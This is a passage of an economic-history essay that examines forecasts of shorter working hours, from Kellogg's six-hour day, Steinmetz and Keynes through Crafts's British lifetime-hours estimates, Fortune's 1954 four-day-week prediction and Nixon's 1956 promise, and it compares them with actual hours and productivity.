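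In the early 1930s the four shifts added little to costs beyond the expense of more supervisors. Benefits later grew, and managers tried to scale them to hours worked while the union pressed for increases. The growth in benefits is a good explanation of why the company wanted longer shifts after the war, but a weaker one of the first disputes in the late 1930s, which were largely about overtime and which departments the six-hour day should cover. A rise of a few percent in hourly costs would also have mattered less if six-hour workers had stayed much more productive.

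Workers' preference for higher pay explains the men's choices better than the women's. Senior men had the most to gain from overtime, and the 1941 contract protected them by requiring the company to lay off people with less than five years' service before cutting a division below 30 hours a week. But a majority of both men and women chose shorter hours in 1946. If half of the men were on eight-hour shifts by 1947, it was probably less because their preferences had changed than because the company was offering more money for longer shifts. The 1984 vote shows even less about what workers wanted, because they voted under the threat of losing their jobs.

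Hunnicutt gives most weight to a change in managers' ideas. In the 1930s they saw free time as one of the benefits of industrial progress. After the war they saw progress as more work for more people, and treated job creation as a national goal rather than one for a single firm. They adopted the "human relations" school of management, which taught that good leadership could make work satisfying in itself. Hunnicutt found these ideas in the company's leadership guides and in interviews with former managers. However, managers adopted them while employee benefits were rising and the union was making new demands, so it is hard to separate the effect of the ideas from the effect of costs.

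Hunnicutt's evidence about workers is unusually rich but uneven. It includes the Women's Bureau's 434 interviews, 124 of his own and 241 survey replies. The Bureau interviewed only women, so evidence of what men thought in the early 1930s comes mainly from later votes and recollections. Hunnicutt's own interviews and survey reached only people who were still alive and willing to answer decades later. Their memories of pay may also be unreliable. Nearly half of those surveyed recalled a cut, well below the 77 percent of the women for whom payroll records show one, though the two groups were not the same.

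The podcast Love Your Work criticises Hunnicutt's treatment of the men who chose eight hours. Hunnicutt suggests that they increasingly found their identity and a sense of control in their jobs, but he does not compare their earnings with the cost of living or examine what their families needed. The podcast also argues that if a shorter day were more profitable, firms that offered one would have outcompeted the rest. That argument is weaker for Kellogg's than it looks, because rivals could have copied much of what made the plant more productive, such as better machinery and reorganised work, while keeping their eight-hour shifts.

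## Steinmetz's four-hour day and Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Unlike Lever and Kellogg, who tried to shorten the working day in their own factories, Charles Steinmetz and John Maynard Keynes wrote about whole economies a century ahead. In 1923 Steinmetz, the chief consulting engineer of General Electric, wrote that four hours a day would be enough to do all essential work in 2023. In 1930 Keynes suggested a fifteen-hour week for his readers' grandchildren. Both men expected output per hour to multiply, and it did, but hours fell much less than their figures suggest. Steinmetz was estimating how much work would be essential, and Keynes was guessing how much work people would still want when they no longer needed to do much, so neither figure was a plain forecast of the average working week.

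### Steinmetz and the four-hour day

Steinmetz argued for a four-hour day long before he put a date on it. Washington Socialist's *World's Greatest Electrical Engineer Talks on Socialism and Its Aims* (1914) reprints an interview in which he said that eight hours was "far too long" for a person to tend a machine and that the day should fall to four. A lifelong socialist, he thought that production for profit wasted much labour. He counted as "work" only what people do because they must, and put his own at half an hour a day, excluding the twelve to fourteen hours he spent on engineering, which he enjoyed.

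He said in the same interview that labour-saving machines had so far greatly increased production instead of reducing hours, which is the main difficulty with such forecasts. Each machine still needed a person to tend it, he said, and he expected automatic machines, which do not, to change this.

In August 1923, Steinmetz wrote that a four-hour day "would accomplish all essential work in 2023", according to Time's *Dr. Steinmetz*, an obituary published that autumn. Newspapers around the world repeated the claim with small changes. An Australian paper quoted by the NZ Herald reported that mankind "will not have to work more than four hours a day". *Charles Proteus Steinmetz* (1923), in the communist youth magazine The Young Worker, reported him as saying that four hours could do the work of the world. A New Zealand editorial, Papers Past's *A Century Hence*, said he foresaw people labouring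 no more than four hours, which turned a claim about what four hours of work could accomplish into a forecast of how long people would work.

Steinmetz's forecasts about technology were mixed. In an interview reported in January 1923 (*What the Next Century May See*, Papers Past), he correctly predicted that linked generating stations would supply the whole country with electricity in much less than a hundred years. But he also expected water power to provide all heat, light and power, and he doubted that radio would ever transmit vision in a practical way.

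Steinmetz's four-hour day was a cautious estimate of how far working hours could fall. Workers can halve an eight-hour day without losing output if they produce twice as much per hour. At the growth rates that Ramey and Francis's figures imply, American workers reached that point in about 1955. By 2005 they could have matched the output of 1923 in roughly an hour and a quarter a day. These rough calculations assume the living standards of 1923. Steinmetz's claim also depends on what counts as essential, and many people would now include antibiotics, which nobody could buy in 1923.

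Steinmetz's forecast was wrong about hours. American annual hours per worker fell from 2,316 in 1929 to 1,765 in 2019, according to Beretta, Bariviera and colleagues (2024) in *Productivity and Keynes's 15-Hour Work Week Prediction for 2030*. That 24 percent fall is about half of what a cut from an eight-hour day to a four-hour day would require.

Many critics in 1923 worried less about whether the forecast was right than about what people would do with the time. One complained that people already turned to jazz because they could not fill their few spare hours. The journalist Jason Feifer collected other reactions for a podcast. The Wooster Telegram came closer to objecting to the forecast itself, saying that the spirit of competition would have to go before the four-hour day could come. Another New Zealand editorial, *A Four-Hour Day* (1924, archived on Papers Past), argued that electricity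 might shorten the day for manual workers but would never replace thought, so "brain workers" would have it no easier.

Steinmetz's forecast looks more accurate under his own narrow definition of work. Jason Crawford's Roots of Progress essay *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* cites the economist Robert Gordon's classification of American jobs. Gordon counted farming, blue-collar labour and domestic service as disagreeable, and their share of jobs fell from 47 percent in 1910 to 3 percent in 2009. The classification is crude, since some farmers like farming and some office workers hate their jobs. Still, the kind of drudgery Steinmetz wanted to abolish has probably shrunk much more than working hours have.

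### The engineers' figures of the 1930s

Steinmetz was one of many engineers who predicted how long people would work each day once machines did more of the work. JF Ptak Science Books (2019), a bookseller's blog, quotes a 1911 report that Thomas Edison expected machines to do all manual labour, making more than five or six hours of work a day unnecessary. Gizmodo's *Work Days of Two Hours (1923)* reproduces a February 1923 article in which the engineer Walter Polakov predicted that people would work no more than two hours a day in 2022. Polakov pointed out that the working day had fallen from sixteen hours to eight over the previous century. Halving it again would have given four hours, and cutting another eight would have given none. The only reason he gave for choosing two was "the advance in technique".

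Such figures became more common during the Depression. The economist Stuart Chase collected several in his 1934 book *The Economy of Abundance*, which The Roots of Progress quotes at length. The table lists them with one from American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* and one from Papers Past's *Scientist's Forecast*, a newspaper report of January 1933.

| Who | Figure | What it described |
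|---|---|---|
| The technocrats | 16 hours a week, with $20,000 a year for every family | What North American industry could provide |
| Harold Loeb, a technocrat | About 4 hours a day, 4 days a week | The most that anyone would have to work |
| Walter Polakov | 24 hours a week, 50 weeks a year | What would be "enough" |
| Harold Rugg | 16 to 20 hours a week | The work needed for a minimum living standard 10 to 20 times that of 1929 |
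| Buckminster Fuller | 364 hours a year from 4 million workers | The work needed for the survival of all Americans |
| Fred Henderson | About six months' work a year | An alternative to multiplying production tenfold |
| C. C. Furnas, a Yale chemical engineer | 2 hours a day | A first estimate of the eventual average working day |

Only Furnas's figure is a forecast of how long people would work. The others describe what industry could produce, and most came with a political condition. Chase believed that waste held industry back and that an "Industrial General Staff" appointed by the president could double the standard of living. The Roots of Progress concludes from such passages that many of the writers may only have been illustrating how much industry could produce. This reading fits the wording well. It also means that the short weeks did not fail as forecasts, because no government reorganised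 industry as the writers wanted.

The technocrats made the boldest promise. The cover of The Technocrats' Magazine (1933) presented a choice between thirty million people out of work and $20,000 a year (about $400,000 in today's money) for every family. The technocrats' leader, Howard Scott, wanted engineers and technical experts to run the country. Time's *Technocrat* reported that some three dozen unemployed engineers, architects and draftsmen were working on an "Energy Survey of North America" from offices at Columbia University. They planned to chart the energy, labour and output behind 3,000 commodities.

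The survey's figures could not support that promise. According to Time's *Technocrats*, a ton of steel took 70 hours of labour in 1900 and 13 in 1929, which implies that output per hour grew by nearly 6 percent a year, more than three times the rate for the whole American economy over about the same period. Extrapolating from steel to the whole economy would have greatly overestimated what a sixteen-hour week could produce. Other figures were wrong. Simon Fraser University's *Denouement* recounts how John Van Deventer, the editor of the trade magazine Iron Age, checked them. Scott claimed that output per worker in the iron industry had risen 650-fold in fifty years, but Van Deventer found a 23-fold rise. Scott also claimed that flour output was 30,000 barrels per worker per day, when the true figure was 500.

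Furnas's reasoning was better. He noted that each American commanded about 165 units of mechanical power, up from three in colonial times, but working hours had not fallen in proportion. Industry had used machines to make more goods, and workers kept their jobs by using those goods in their free time. Furnas still expected this to end, because people have limited time to enjoy possessions and he thought the growth in new kinds of goods was probably already slowing. Keynes had made much the same prediction three years earlier.

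The philosopher Bertrand Russell also wrote in favour of a four-hour day in the early 1930s. In the newspaper extract *A Four-Hour Day*, he argued that four hours' work should entitle a person to the necessities and simple comforts of life. He was proposing how society should divide its work, not predicting that it would do so.

### What Keynes wrote in 1930

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) argued that the Depression was a temporary problem of adjustment and that growth would resume. He wrote that capital growing by 2 percent a year multiplies about seven and a half times in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 percent a year. He therefore predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year.

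Keynes assumed that there would be no important wars and no important increase in population, but the Second World War began nine years later, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled since he wrote. Living standards in Britain and the United States still rose about as much as he predicted.

Keynes argued from human needs, without giving figures, that higher income would lead to shorter hours. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because meeting them makes them superior to others. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, but thought that absolute needs might be met sooner than people expected, and that people would then prefer to spend their energies on something other than earning. His forecast of leisure depends on this argument, because people can become eight times richer and still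 work long hours if relative needs or newly invented goods take up most of the extra income.

Keynes based his fifteen-hour week on people's need for work, not on a calculation of how much labour production would require. He thought people had such a deep habit of striving that they would need some work to be content, and that they would share out whatever work was left as widely as possible. Three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week might then "put off the problem for a great while", the problem being how to fill the rest of the time. Three hours a day, he wrote, would be enough "to satisfy the old Adam in most of us", meaning ingrained human nature. Production would presumably need no more than fifteen hours a week, and perhaps far fewer, but he did not estimate how many.

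Keynes's date for the fifteen-hour week is also looser than people usually assume. He gave a firm hundred-year date only for the rise in living standards. He expected the economic problem to be solved "or be at least within sight of solution" by then, and near the end of the essay he warned that avarice would have to remain useful for at least another hundred years. A strict reader could therefore place the fifteen-hour week some time after 2030. Most economists treat it as a forecast for 2030, which is reasonable because Keynes introduced the discussion by asking readers to imagine being eight times better off in a hundred years.

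Keynes expected faster change in the near future. Within his own lifetime, he wrote, people might be able to do all the work of farming, mining and manufacturing with a quarter of the usual effort. At the average growth rate of American productivity after 1930, a fourfold gain takes about 60 years. Productivity in farming and manufacturing may well have grown faster than that average, but Keynes died in 1946, only 16 years into that period.

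### Hours and output in Britain since 1931

In *The 15-Hour Week* (2021), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts compared Keynes's essay with what happened in Britain. He used men's hours because Keynes was clearly writing about men's work. Real output per head in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level, already within Keynes's range with nearly twenty years to go. Men's annual hours, after allowing for holidays, sickness, strikes and part-time work, fell from 2,500 to 1,840, or from 48.1 to 35.4 a week averaged over 52 weeks. Keynes's fifteen-hour week would be 780 hours a year.

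Crafts also expressed the forecast as a gain in time outside paid work. A person who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week. In 1931 the average man had 63.9 of those hours left after paid work for leisure and unpaid work at home, such as cooking, cleaning and repairs. A fifteen-hour week would have raised that to 97 hours, an increase of 51.8 percent. By 2011 it had risen to 76.6, an increase of 19.9 percent. The pace was not picking up, since men's annual working hours fell by only about 11 percent between 1981 and 2011.

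The leisure-share formula given earlier shows which part of the forecast went wrong. Neither Crafts nor Keynes made the following calculation, which uses Crafts's figures. Going from 48.1 hours to 15 divides working hours by about 3.2, so the growth factor for output per hour has to be about 3.2 times the growth factor for output per head. The leisure share is then the logarithm of 3.2 divided by the logarithm of the growth factor for output per hour.

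| | Rise in output per head | Weekly hours at the end | Implied rise in output per hour | Leisure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes, lower living standard | 4 times | 15 | 13 times | 46% |
| Keynes, higher living standard | 8 times | 15 | 26 times | 36% |
| Britain, 1931 to 2011 | 5.15 times | 35.4 | 7 times | 16% |

Keynes was therefore predicting that people would take more than a third of their productivity gains as free time, but British men took about a sixth. If they had taken a share in Keynes's range, Britain's actual productivity growth would have cut their working week to about 20 to 24 hours by 2011. At the share they actually took, the productivity growth Keynes predicted would still leave them working about 29 to 32 hours in 2030. His larger error was therefore about the share taken as free time. Economists have attributed the lower share to the pull of higher pay, new goods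 and competition for status, among other things.

Productivity also grew somewhat more slowly than Keynes's forecasts of growth and leisure together required. Output per hour rose by about 2.4 percent a year from 1931 to 2011, and the forecasts require between 2.6 and 3.2 percent a year for a century. The two forecasts are connected, although economists often conclude that Keynes was right about growth and wrong about leisure. Britain reached five times its 1931 output per head partly because the working week did not fall to fifteen hours. At 2011 productivity, a fifteen-hour week would have produced only about 2.2 times the 1931 level.

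The calculation uses output per head because Crafts's table does not give output per worker. Unlike output per worker, output per head can rise simply because more people have jobs, and more British women took jobs over these decades. The calculation also mismatches men's hours with everyone's output. These errors are probably small compared with the gap. If output per worker had only quadrupled, the British leisure share would be about 18 percent.

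For the United States, Beretta and colleagues blame productivity alone. They estimate that a fifteen-hour week with six times the 1929 output per worker would require $178.50 of output per hour in 2030, and project that Americans will produce only 44 percent of that. They conclude that Americans work long hours because they have to, not because they want to. The comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because output per worker is hours multiplied by output per hour. An economy that reaches six times its old output with long hours must therefore have lower hourly productivity than one that reaches it with short hours, whatever people's reasons for choosing the higher output. By the same figures, a fifteen-hour week in 2030 would still give each American worker about 2.7 times the output of 1929. Whether people have to work longer than that depends on what they regard as necessary, which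 is the question Keynes raised.

### Counting hours over a lifetime

Some writers have defended the old forecasts by counting the hours people work over a lifetime. In his newsletter article *What People of 1923 Predicted About 2023*, Feifer (2023) argued that Steinmetz was roughly right, citing a study that found the average British worker's lifetime hours fell from 124,000 in 1856 to 69,000 in 1981. But that comparison starts 67 years before Steinmetz's forecast, so it credits him with reductions that had already happened. Steinmetz also said nothing about lifetime hours. Crafts's version of the argument is more careful, because he starts in 1931 and works out what a forecaster at the time could have expected.

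The calculation begins with a man of 20 and asks how many years of retirement he can expect. For each age from 50 to 89, Crafts estimated the chance that the man is still alive, is still working and retires at that age. He subtracted half of those who die during the year, on the assumption that they die before leaving work. He multiplied each chance by the number of years a man of that age can expect to live and added up the results. The answer was 4.66 years in 1931 and 16.37 in 2011. Two short formulas then divide the man's waking life:

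Paid work = (e − R) × H

Leisure and home production = 5,844 × e − (e − R) × H

Here e is the number of years a man of 20 can expect to live beyond that age, R is the number of those years he can expect to spend in retirement, and H is his annual working hours. A year has 5,844 waking hours if he sleeps eight hours a night. In 1931 e was 47.1, R was 4.66 and H was 2,500, so he could expect to do (47.1 − 4.66) × 2,500, or about 106,100, hours of paid work. In 2011 e was 59.4, and expected paid work was about 79,200 hours.

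Keynes never made a lifetime forecast, so Crafts constructed one. For life expectancy he used the demographer Enid Charles's well-known 1935 projections, in which death rates fell for another thirty years below the age of 70 and did not fall at all above it. The result matches the life table for 1961, and Crafts assumed that Keynes would have expected no higher life expectancy by 2030. He also assumed that Keynes would have expected every man to stop work by 65, the state pension age, and to do no more housework than in 1931. Few married women then had jobs, and many people saw a wife's paid work as a sign of need that prosperity would remove.

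| Man aged 20 | 1931 | 2011 | Crafts's version of Keynes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work, hours | 106,100 | 79,175 | 35,233 |
| Home production, hours | 12,183 | 44,496 | 13,025 |
| Leisure, hours | 156,969 | 223,463 | 245,695 |
| Leisure and home production together, hours | 169,152 | 267,959 | 258,720 |

Leisure and home production together rose by 58.4 percent, compared with the 53.0 percent that Crafts thinks Keynes would have predicted. By this measure, the increase exceeded the forecast nearly twenty years early.

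Most of that gain came from living longer. A 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect to live 12.3 years longer than one in 1931 and to spend 11.7 more years in retirement. Expected working life barely changed, rising from 42.4 years to 43.0. By Crafts's formulas, men's free time would have risen about 42 percent if life expectancy and retirement had changed as they did but annual hours had stayed at their 1931 level. The cut in annual hours alone would have raised it about 17 percent. Men's free time before retirement rose only 21.4 percent, and more than half of that came from longer holidays, which went from 2.2 weeks a year to 5.8.

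The favourable result also depends on Crafts's assumption that Keynes would have foreseen little of the rise in longevity. If Keynes had known the life expectancy and retirement patterns of 2011, a fifteen-hour week would have implied about 313,600 hours of lifetime free time by the same method, 85 percent more than in 1931. The actual increase was 58.4 percent. Crafts's assumption is reasonable for 1930 and rests on good demographic evidence. But it means that lifetime free time exceeded the forecast because people lived longer than expected, even though they still worked far more hours each year than Keynes suggested.

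The increase also looks larger because the figures apply a single year's death and retirement rates to the rest of a man's life. Men who were 20 in 1931 lived to see both improve. Using the rates each generation went on to experience, Crafts puts expected retirement at 9.84 years for the men of 1931 and 17.88 for those of 2011, a gain of about 8 years instead of 12. The rise in lifetime free time would probably be smaller on that basis too.

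Men's lifetime leisure rose by 42.4 percent, less than the 56.5 percent that Crafts estimates Keynes would have expected, even on a modest reading of his forecast. Crafts attributes the shortfall to housework, which he estimates more than tripled over a man's lifetime as married women took jobs. The starting point is partly guesswork, because Britain has no time diaries from 1931. Crafts followed the American pattern and assumed that men before retirement then did half as much unpaid work as in the 1970s. Assuming a quarter or three quarters instead gives a rise in leisure of 37 or 48 percent, each still below the corresponding forecast. These figures exclude women, whose lifetime paid hours probably changed very differently, since the share of married women with jobs rose from 10 percent in 1931 to 49 percent in 1971.

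The gains also varied among men. In 2014 men with degrees worked about 332 minutes a day and men with little education about 318, although in 1974 those with degrees had worked much less. The 1924 editorial was right about brain workers to that extent. But educated men live longer, and Crafts estimates that a 20-year-old man with a degree in 2011 could expect about 5.5 more years of retirement than one with no qualifications, and about 40,000 more hours of leisure over his lifetime.

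Whether retirement counts as much as a shorter week is partly a matter of values. Robert and Edward Skidelsky have argued that it must be wrong to leave so much leisure to the last years of life, when people may be less able to enjoy it. Crafts replies that British people reported higher life satisfaction at 65 and 70 than at any age between 20 and 65. That is some evidence that retirement is good leisure, but people might still have preferred to have some of the time earlier. Keynes was clearly thinking of free hours spread through ordinary weeks. In Crafts's version of Keynes's forecast, only 11.5 percent of lifetime leisure comes after retirement, compared with 36.7 percent in 2011.

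Longer retirement may have kept the working week long, because people have to save for it. A man of 65 could expect to live 11.4 more years in 1931 and 18.3 in 2011, so by 2011 he needed about 1.6 times the savings to live equally well. Crafts gives the example of a worker whose pension will be two thirds of final salary and who goes half time at 55. The worker loses five years' full pay over the next ten years and then half the pension for life. The total loss is about 8.8 years' pay at 1931 life expectancy and about 11 at 2011 life expectancy. Crafts does not measure how many hours this effect added to the working week.

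## The four-day week that Fortune expected by 1980

In July 1954 Daniel Seligman, an editor at the American business magazine Fortune, calculated that a 32-hour, four-day week would spread throughout the economy outside farming in about 25 years. He assumed that workers would take 40 percent of their productivity gains as shorter hours, whereas Keynes never said what share he expected people to take as free time. Productivity then grew at about the rate Seligman expected, but workers took far less than 40 percent of the gain as free time, and the five-day week was still standard in 1979.

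### The survey of 100 companies

Seligman's article, which Ecological Headstand reproduces, opened with a Fortune survey on the feasibility of a four-day week. The magazine mailed a questionnaire to fifty industrial firms with more than 30,000 employees and fifty with between 300 and 3,000. No company's spokesmen would call a four-day week both possible and desirable in the fairly near future.

Seligman warned against reading this as a hundred forecasts of no change. Unions now represented the companies' workers, and an executive who called the four-day week feasible would give them a bargaining point and get nothing in return. An executive who told workers not to expect more leisure would damage the company's public image. Both risks encouraged executives to say little, whatever they privately expected. The wording could also fit someone who expected a four-day week but did not want it.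 Seligman does not say how many of the hundred companies replied.

Companies said more about why a four-day week would not suit their own operations. Factories that ran three shifts a day could not easily move to nine-hour shifts, because three of them take 27 hours. Companies that could not cut their operating hours would have to hire more people. A department store open six days a week would need 25 percent more employees if each worked four days.

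At 2.5 percent a year, productivity growth takes about nine years to offset a 25 percent rise in labour costs. Factories could reasonably expect such gains, but they would be harder to achieve in a shop that needs somebody behind each counter. The retailers' objection was therefore stronger than the cost argument steel makers had used against Ford in 1926.

Seligman thought employers were wrong to doubt that workers wanted more time off. He pointed to a $30 billion leisure market, the boom in do-it-yourself goods and the traffic jams on Sunday afternoons. He also quoted a union official who said that the government could tax a raise but had not found a way to tax a day off. A tax on pay does reduce what a worker gives up by taking an hour off, which weakens the substitution effect. The leisure market is weaker evidence, because people who buy boats and power tools need income as well as free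 time, so their spending could rise without any cut in hours.

### The 40 percent assumption

Seligman wrote that output per hour had risen by 2 or 3 percent a year for more than fifty years. Fortune estimated that American workers had taken about 60 percent of the gains since 1929 as income and about 40 percent as leisure. If both patterns continued and there was no war or long depression, the average week outside farming would fall to about 32 hours in about 25 years.

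The leisure-share formula gives nearly the same answer. If productivity grew by 2.5 percent a year, a 40-hour week would shrink to 40 × exp(−0.4 × 0.025 × 25), or about 31 hours, after 25 years. It would reach 32 hours after 28 years with annual productivity growth of 2 percent, and after 19 years with 3 percent.

Seligman added that Americans could have a four-day week much sooner if they worked nine hours a day. The week would then only have to fall to 36 hours, which would take 9 to 13 years at the same growth rates. He therefore estimated that this version could arrive in the 1960s.

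First National City Bank of New York made a similar calculation in a 1957 newsletter, according to *May Day*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear. The bank also assumed productivity growth of 2 to 3 percent a year, but expected the gains to be split between higher wages and shorter hours as they had been from 1909 to 1941. It calculated that the 32-hour week would arrive in 31 years, in 1988. If workers took the whole gain as shorter hours, they could have it in eight years.

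At a given growth rate, the time needed is inversely proportional to the share of the gain that workers take as leisure. The estimates were eight years if workers took all of the gain this way and 31 years at the bank's share, so the bank was expecting them to take about 26 percent, well below Fortune's 40 percent.

Other forecasts of the period were bolder. Angry Bear cites a labour economist who predicted in 1949 that Americans would work 20 hours a week by 1990 and ten by 2050. If productivity grew 2.4 percent a year, halving a 40-hour week in 41 years would use about 70 percent of the gains. Keynes had become more modest by 1945, when he wrote to the poet T. S. Eliot suggesting a 35-hour week for the United States just after the war.

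### Hours and productivity by 1979

Productivity grew by 2.4 percent a year between 1954 and 1979, according to Angry Bear, almost exactly the middle of Fortune's range. The longer record also supported Seligman. In *Statues of Daedalus*, the socialist writer Michael Harrington (1965) put the growth in American output per hour at 2.4 percent a year from 1909 to 1962, and at 3.1 percent from 1958 to 1963. If workers had taken 40 percent of the gain after the article as shorter hours, the average week would have reached 32 hours in 1977 or 1978.

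The four-day week did not come close to arriving by 1980. The table compares Fortune's forecast with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll average for private nonfarm firms and with Huberman and Minns's figures for the whole country. The leisure shares for actual hours assume productivity growth of 2.4 percent a year throughout.

| | Hours at the start | Hours at the end | Leisure share |
|---|---|---|---|
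| Fortune's forecast, 1954 to 1979 | 40 a week | 32 a week | 40% |
| Payroll average per job, 1954 to 1979 | 39.1 a week | 35.7 a week | 15% |
| Full-time week, 1950 to 1980 | 42.4 a week | 39.1 a week | 11% |
| Annual hours per worker, 1950 to 1980 | 2,008 a year | 1,853 a year | 11% |

The average week in 1979 was roughly 38 or 39 hours in the Bureau's household survey, longer than in the payroll records. At a leisure share of 11 percent, a 40-hour week would take about 83 years to fall to 32 hours, so Fortune's four-day week would arrive in about 2037.

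By 1979 the payroll average had fallen slightly below 36 hours, the level at which Seligman thought people could work four nine-hour days. But no general four-day week followed, because much of the decline came from growth in part-time jobs, especially in shops and services, while factories stayed at about 40 hours. The payroll average has not fallen to 32 hours since.

Fortune looked back on its own optimism in *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014). The article reports that Americans worked about 1,800 hours a year in 1972 and about 1,700 in 2011, and that hours fell twice as fast between 1953 and 1972 as they did afterwards. That implies about 1,900 hours in 1953 and a fall of roughly 5 percent over the next 19 years. Seligman had expected the working week to shrink by 20 percent in 25 years.

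He mistakenly treated an unusual period as normal. He measured the leisure share from 1929, so his figure included the Depression, when employers shared out scarce work, and the 1938 law that made overtime expensive. Both helped cut the full-time week from 48 hours to a little over 40, and neither was likely to happen again in a prosperous economy. The bank's period, 1909 to 1941, also included the Depression, along with the rapid fall in hours between 1913 and 1929.

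Seligman's forecast would have been more accurate if he had based it on an earlier period. American annual hours fell from 3,096 in 1870 to 2,900 in 1913. If productivity was growing by about 1.7 percent a year, as it did from 1900 to 1930, workers took only about 9 percent of the gain as shorter hours. That is close to the share they took after 1950. The share was high only between 1913 and 1950, when war, depression and legislation changed schedules quickly.

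Workers could also have taken part of the gain as holidays instead of a shorter week. Angry Bear calculates that if workers had taken 40 percent of the actual productivity gains as time off, including ten paid holidays and four weeks' vacation a year, they would have reached a 32-hour week around 1990 and about 26 hours by 2016. Those 30 days off are more than a tenth of a year's working days. Even if Seligman had been right about the share of gains taken as leisure, his forecast of the working week could have been a decade early.

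In a Gallup poll that Time reported when the four-day week seemed likely to become a major union demand, 61 percent of the Americans questioned rejected it and 31 percent supported it. Support was highest among manual workers, the group unions would be bargaining for, but even they were only 39 percent in favor. The poll suggests that employers' refusal to change schedules was not the only reason for the low leisure share. But people get used to their schedules, and their opinions about a free day that almost nobody had tried may be a poor guide to how they would have felt about it later.

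### The 1955 hearings on automation

In October 1955 a congressional subcommittee held nine days of hearings on automation. The witnesses included the presidents of General Electric, Sylvania and Studebaker-Packard, a vice president of Ford, and several union leaders. According to the subcommittee's report, *Automation and Technological Change* (Joint Committee on the Economic Report, 1955), the prospect of a shorter working week within ten years came up repeatedly.

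Most of the industrial witnesses expected little change in working hours in the near term because they thought consumers would prefer new and better products to more free time. Some expected a shortage of workers. The union witnesses were more inclined to expect hours to keep falling markedly.

The executives were right. The subcommittee put the manufacturing week in 1955 at about 40 hours, and in October 2026 it was 40.5. Like the companies in Fortune's survey, the executives had union contracts to negotiate and good reason to discourage hopes of shorter hours. But they also gave a reason that fits what happened, which was that the customers who bought their cars and television sets would keep finding new things to want. Keynes, by contrast, had expected people's needs to level off as they grew richer.

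The subcommittee's figures overstated how fast weekly hours had fallen. The subcommittee compared 40 hours in 1955 with about 60 at the turn of the century, but 60 was roughly the scheduled factory week. The hours people actually worked fell by about 13, not 20.

Walter Reuther, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations and of the car workers' union, gave the most striking example of what machines could do. Time's *Automation* reports that he described an automatic engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that had once needed 117, a 65 percent cut in labour. But a gain on one line adds much less to productivity across the economy, and the subcommittee expected automation to affect only a relatively small part of the labour force directly. It thought many jobs in trade, finance, government and the professions would stay largely as they were.

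Reuther mainly warned the subcommittee about mass unemployment. But the press cable *Automation in U.S.* reports that in June 1956 he also said automation and nuclear energy could bring both higher living standards and a shorter week, and that his union would seek a shorter week when its contracts expired in 1958. Benjamin Fairless, the former head of United States Steel, defended automation on the grounds that it made goods cheaper and that jobs depended on those goods. Time reports that he calculated a 1955 car built with the tools of 1908 would cost well over $65,000, and asked how many jobs there would then be in Detroit, the oilfields and tyre making.

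### David Sarnoff and "The Fabulous Future"

Other business leaders wrote about leisure without giving a number. Fortune asked prominent Americans to describe the country in 1980 and published their essays in 1956 as a book, *The Fabulous Future*. The Kirkus review lists among the contributors the union leader George Meany, the Treasury secretary George Humphrey, the mathematician John von Neumann and David Sarnoff, chairman of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA).

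Sarnoff wrote that all the material progress of his day would look like a "fumbling prelude" when viewed from 1980, as Andrew Yarrow recalls in *Fifty years ago, America's future was limitless. So what happened to optimism?* He was more specific about machines than about working hours. In statements collected in The Wisdom Society's *The Wisdom of Sarnoff and the World of RCA* (1968), he said that automation would in the long run provide more and better jobs, raise living standards and give more people "larger margins of leisure", but he didn't say how many hours people would work or when this would happen.

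Read literally, Sarnoff's forecast of more leisure was right, since annual hours fell by about 8 percent between 1950 and 1980, but a fall of 1 percent would also have made it right. He did not say how much of the gain would go to higher living standards and how much to leisure, although more of one means less of the other. Elsewhere in the collection, he asked where higher productivity might lead and named only two possibilities, unemployment and higher living standards.

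The book's technological forecasts had dates, so readers could check them. Brookings' *Technology's dominant role in our "Fabulous Future"* credits the contributors with foreseeing faster technological change and the defeat of polio. It also lists their failed predictions, including free energy, atomic-powered transport, commuting by personal helicopter and an economy without serious recessions. Productivity grew at the expected rate without any of these, so shorter hours did not depend on them.

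Yarrow also describes a 1953 issue of Time that predicted a worker a century later would produce in seven hours what then took 40. The prediction was about how much workers could produce, not how long they would work, and it was cautious, since it required productivity to grow only about 1.7 percent a year. At the 2.1 percent that American businesses have averaged since 1947, workers would reach that level in the late 2030s, well before 2053.

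### Nixon's promise

The most famous forecast of a four-day week in the 1950s came from a politician, Vice President Richard Nixon. On 22 September 1956, while running for re-election with President Eisenhower, he said that the four-day week was not far off. According to The Intercept (2023), he called his forecasts "not dreams or idle boasts" but projections of the gains of the previous four years. Four years is a very short period from which to project such a change, since the last one had taken decades.

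According to Angry Bear's *The Boundless Thirst for Surplus-Labor* (2017), Reuther sent a telegram asking the administration to propose laws to bring about the shorter week. Nixon replied that "mere artificial legislation" would not achieve it and that labour, management, government and researchers would have to work together. Davis's *Ike 'Overwhelmed' by Tour Reception, But Favors 'Working Like We Might Lose'* (1956) reports that Eisenhower, asked about the idea on 27 September, said a four-day week would be wonderful but that nobody could bring it about by saying so. The exchange left no one responsible for making the forecast come true. Congress could lower the 40-hour overtime threshold, but the administration was not asking it to.

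The forecast still spread. A year later, according to the working-time blogger Sandwichman (2009), Parade magazine asked its readers whether they would ever work a four-day week and told them Nixon thought they would. Yarrow describes Nixon's forecast as a 30-hour week, but the passage The Intercept quotes doesn't specify the hours.

On 7 November 1960, the day before he lost the presidential election, Nixon took questions from television viewers, including one about the 32-hour week from a man from Warren, Michigan. The transcript, *Remarks of Vice President Richard M. Nixon, National Telethon, ABC Network* (1960), shows that Nixon still thought automation made a shorter week inevitable, but he now said "we can't have it now". He blamed both unions' make-work rules and "reactionary" business policies for holding back efficiency. He said the week could become shorter only when the change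 would not reduce production.

If Nixon meant that production should not fall from one year to the next, the economy already met his condition, because output per hour was growing by 2.4 percent a year. Employers could have cut a 40-hour week by nearly an hour each year without producing less. If he meant that a shorter week had to produce as much as a longer one would have in the same year, more automation would not help, because better machines raise the output of the longer week too. The shorter week itself would have to make workers produce more per hour.

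## Computers and the leisure forecasts of the 1960s

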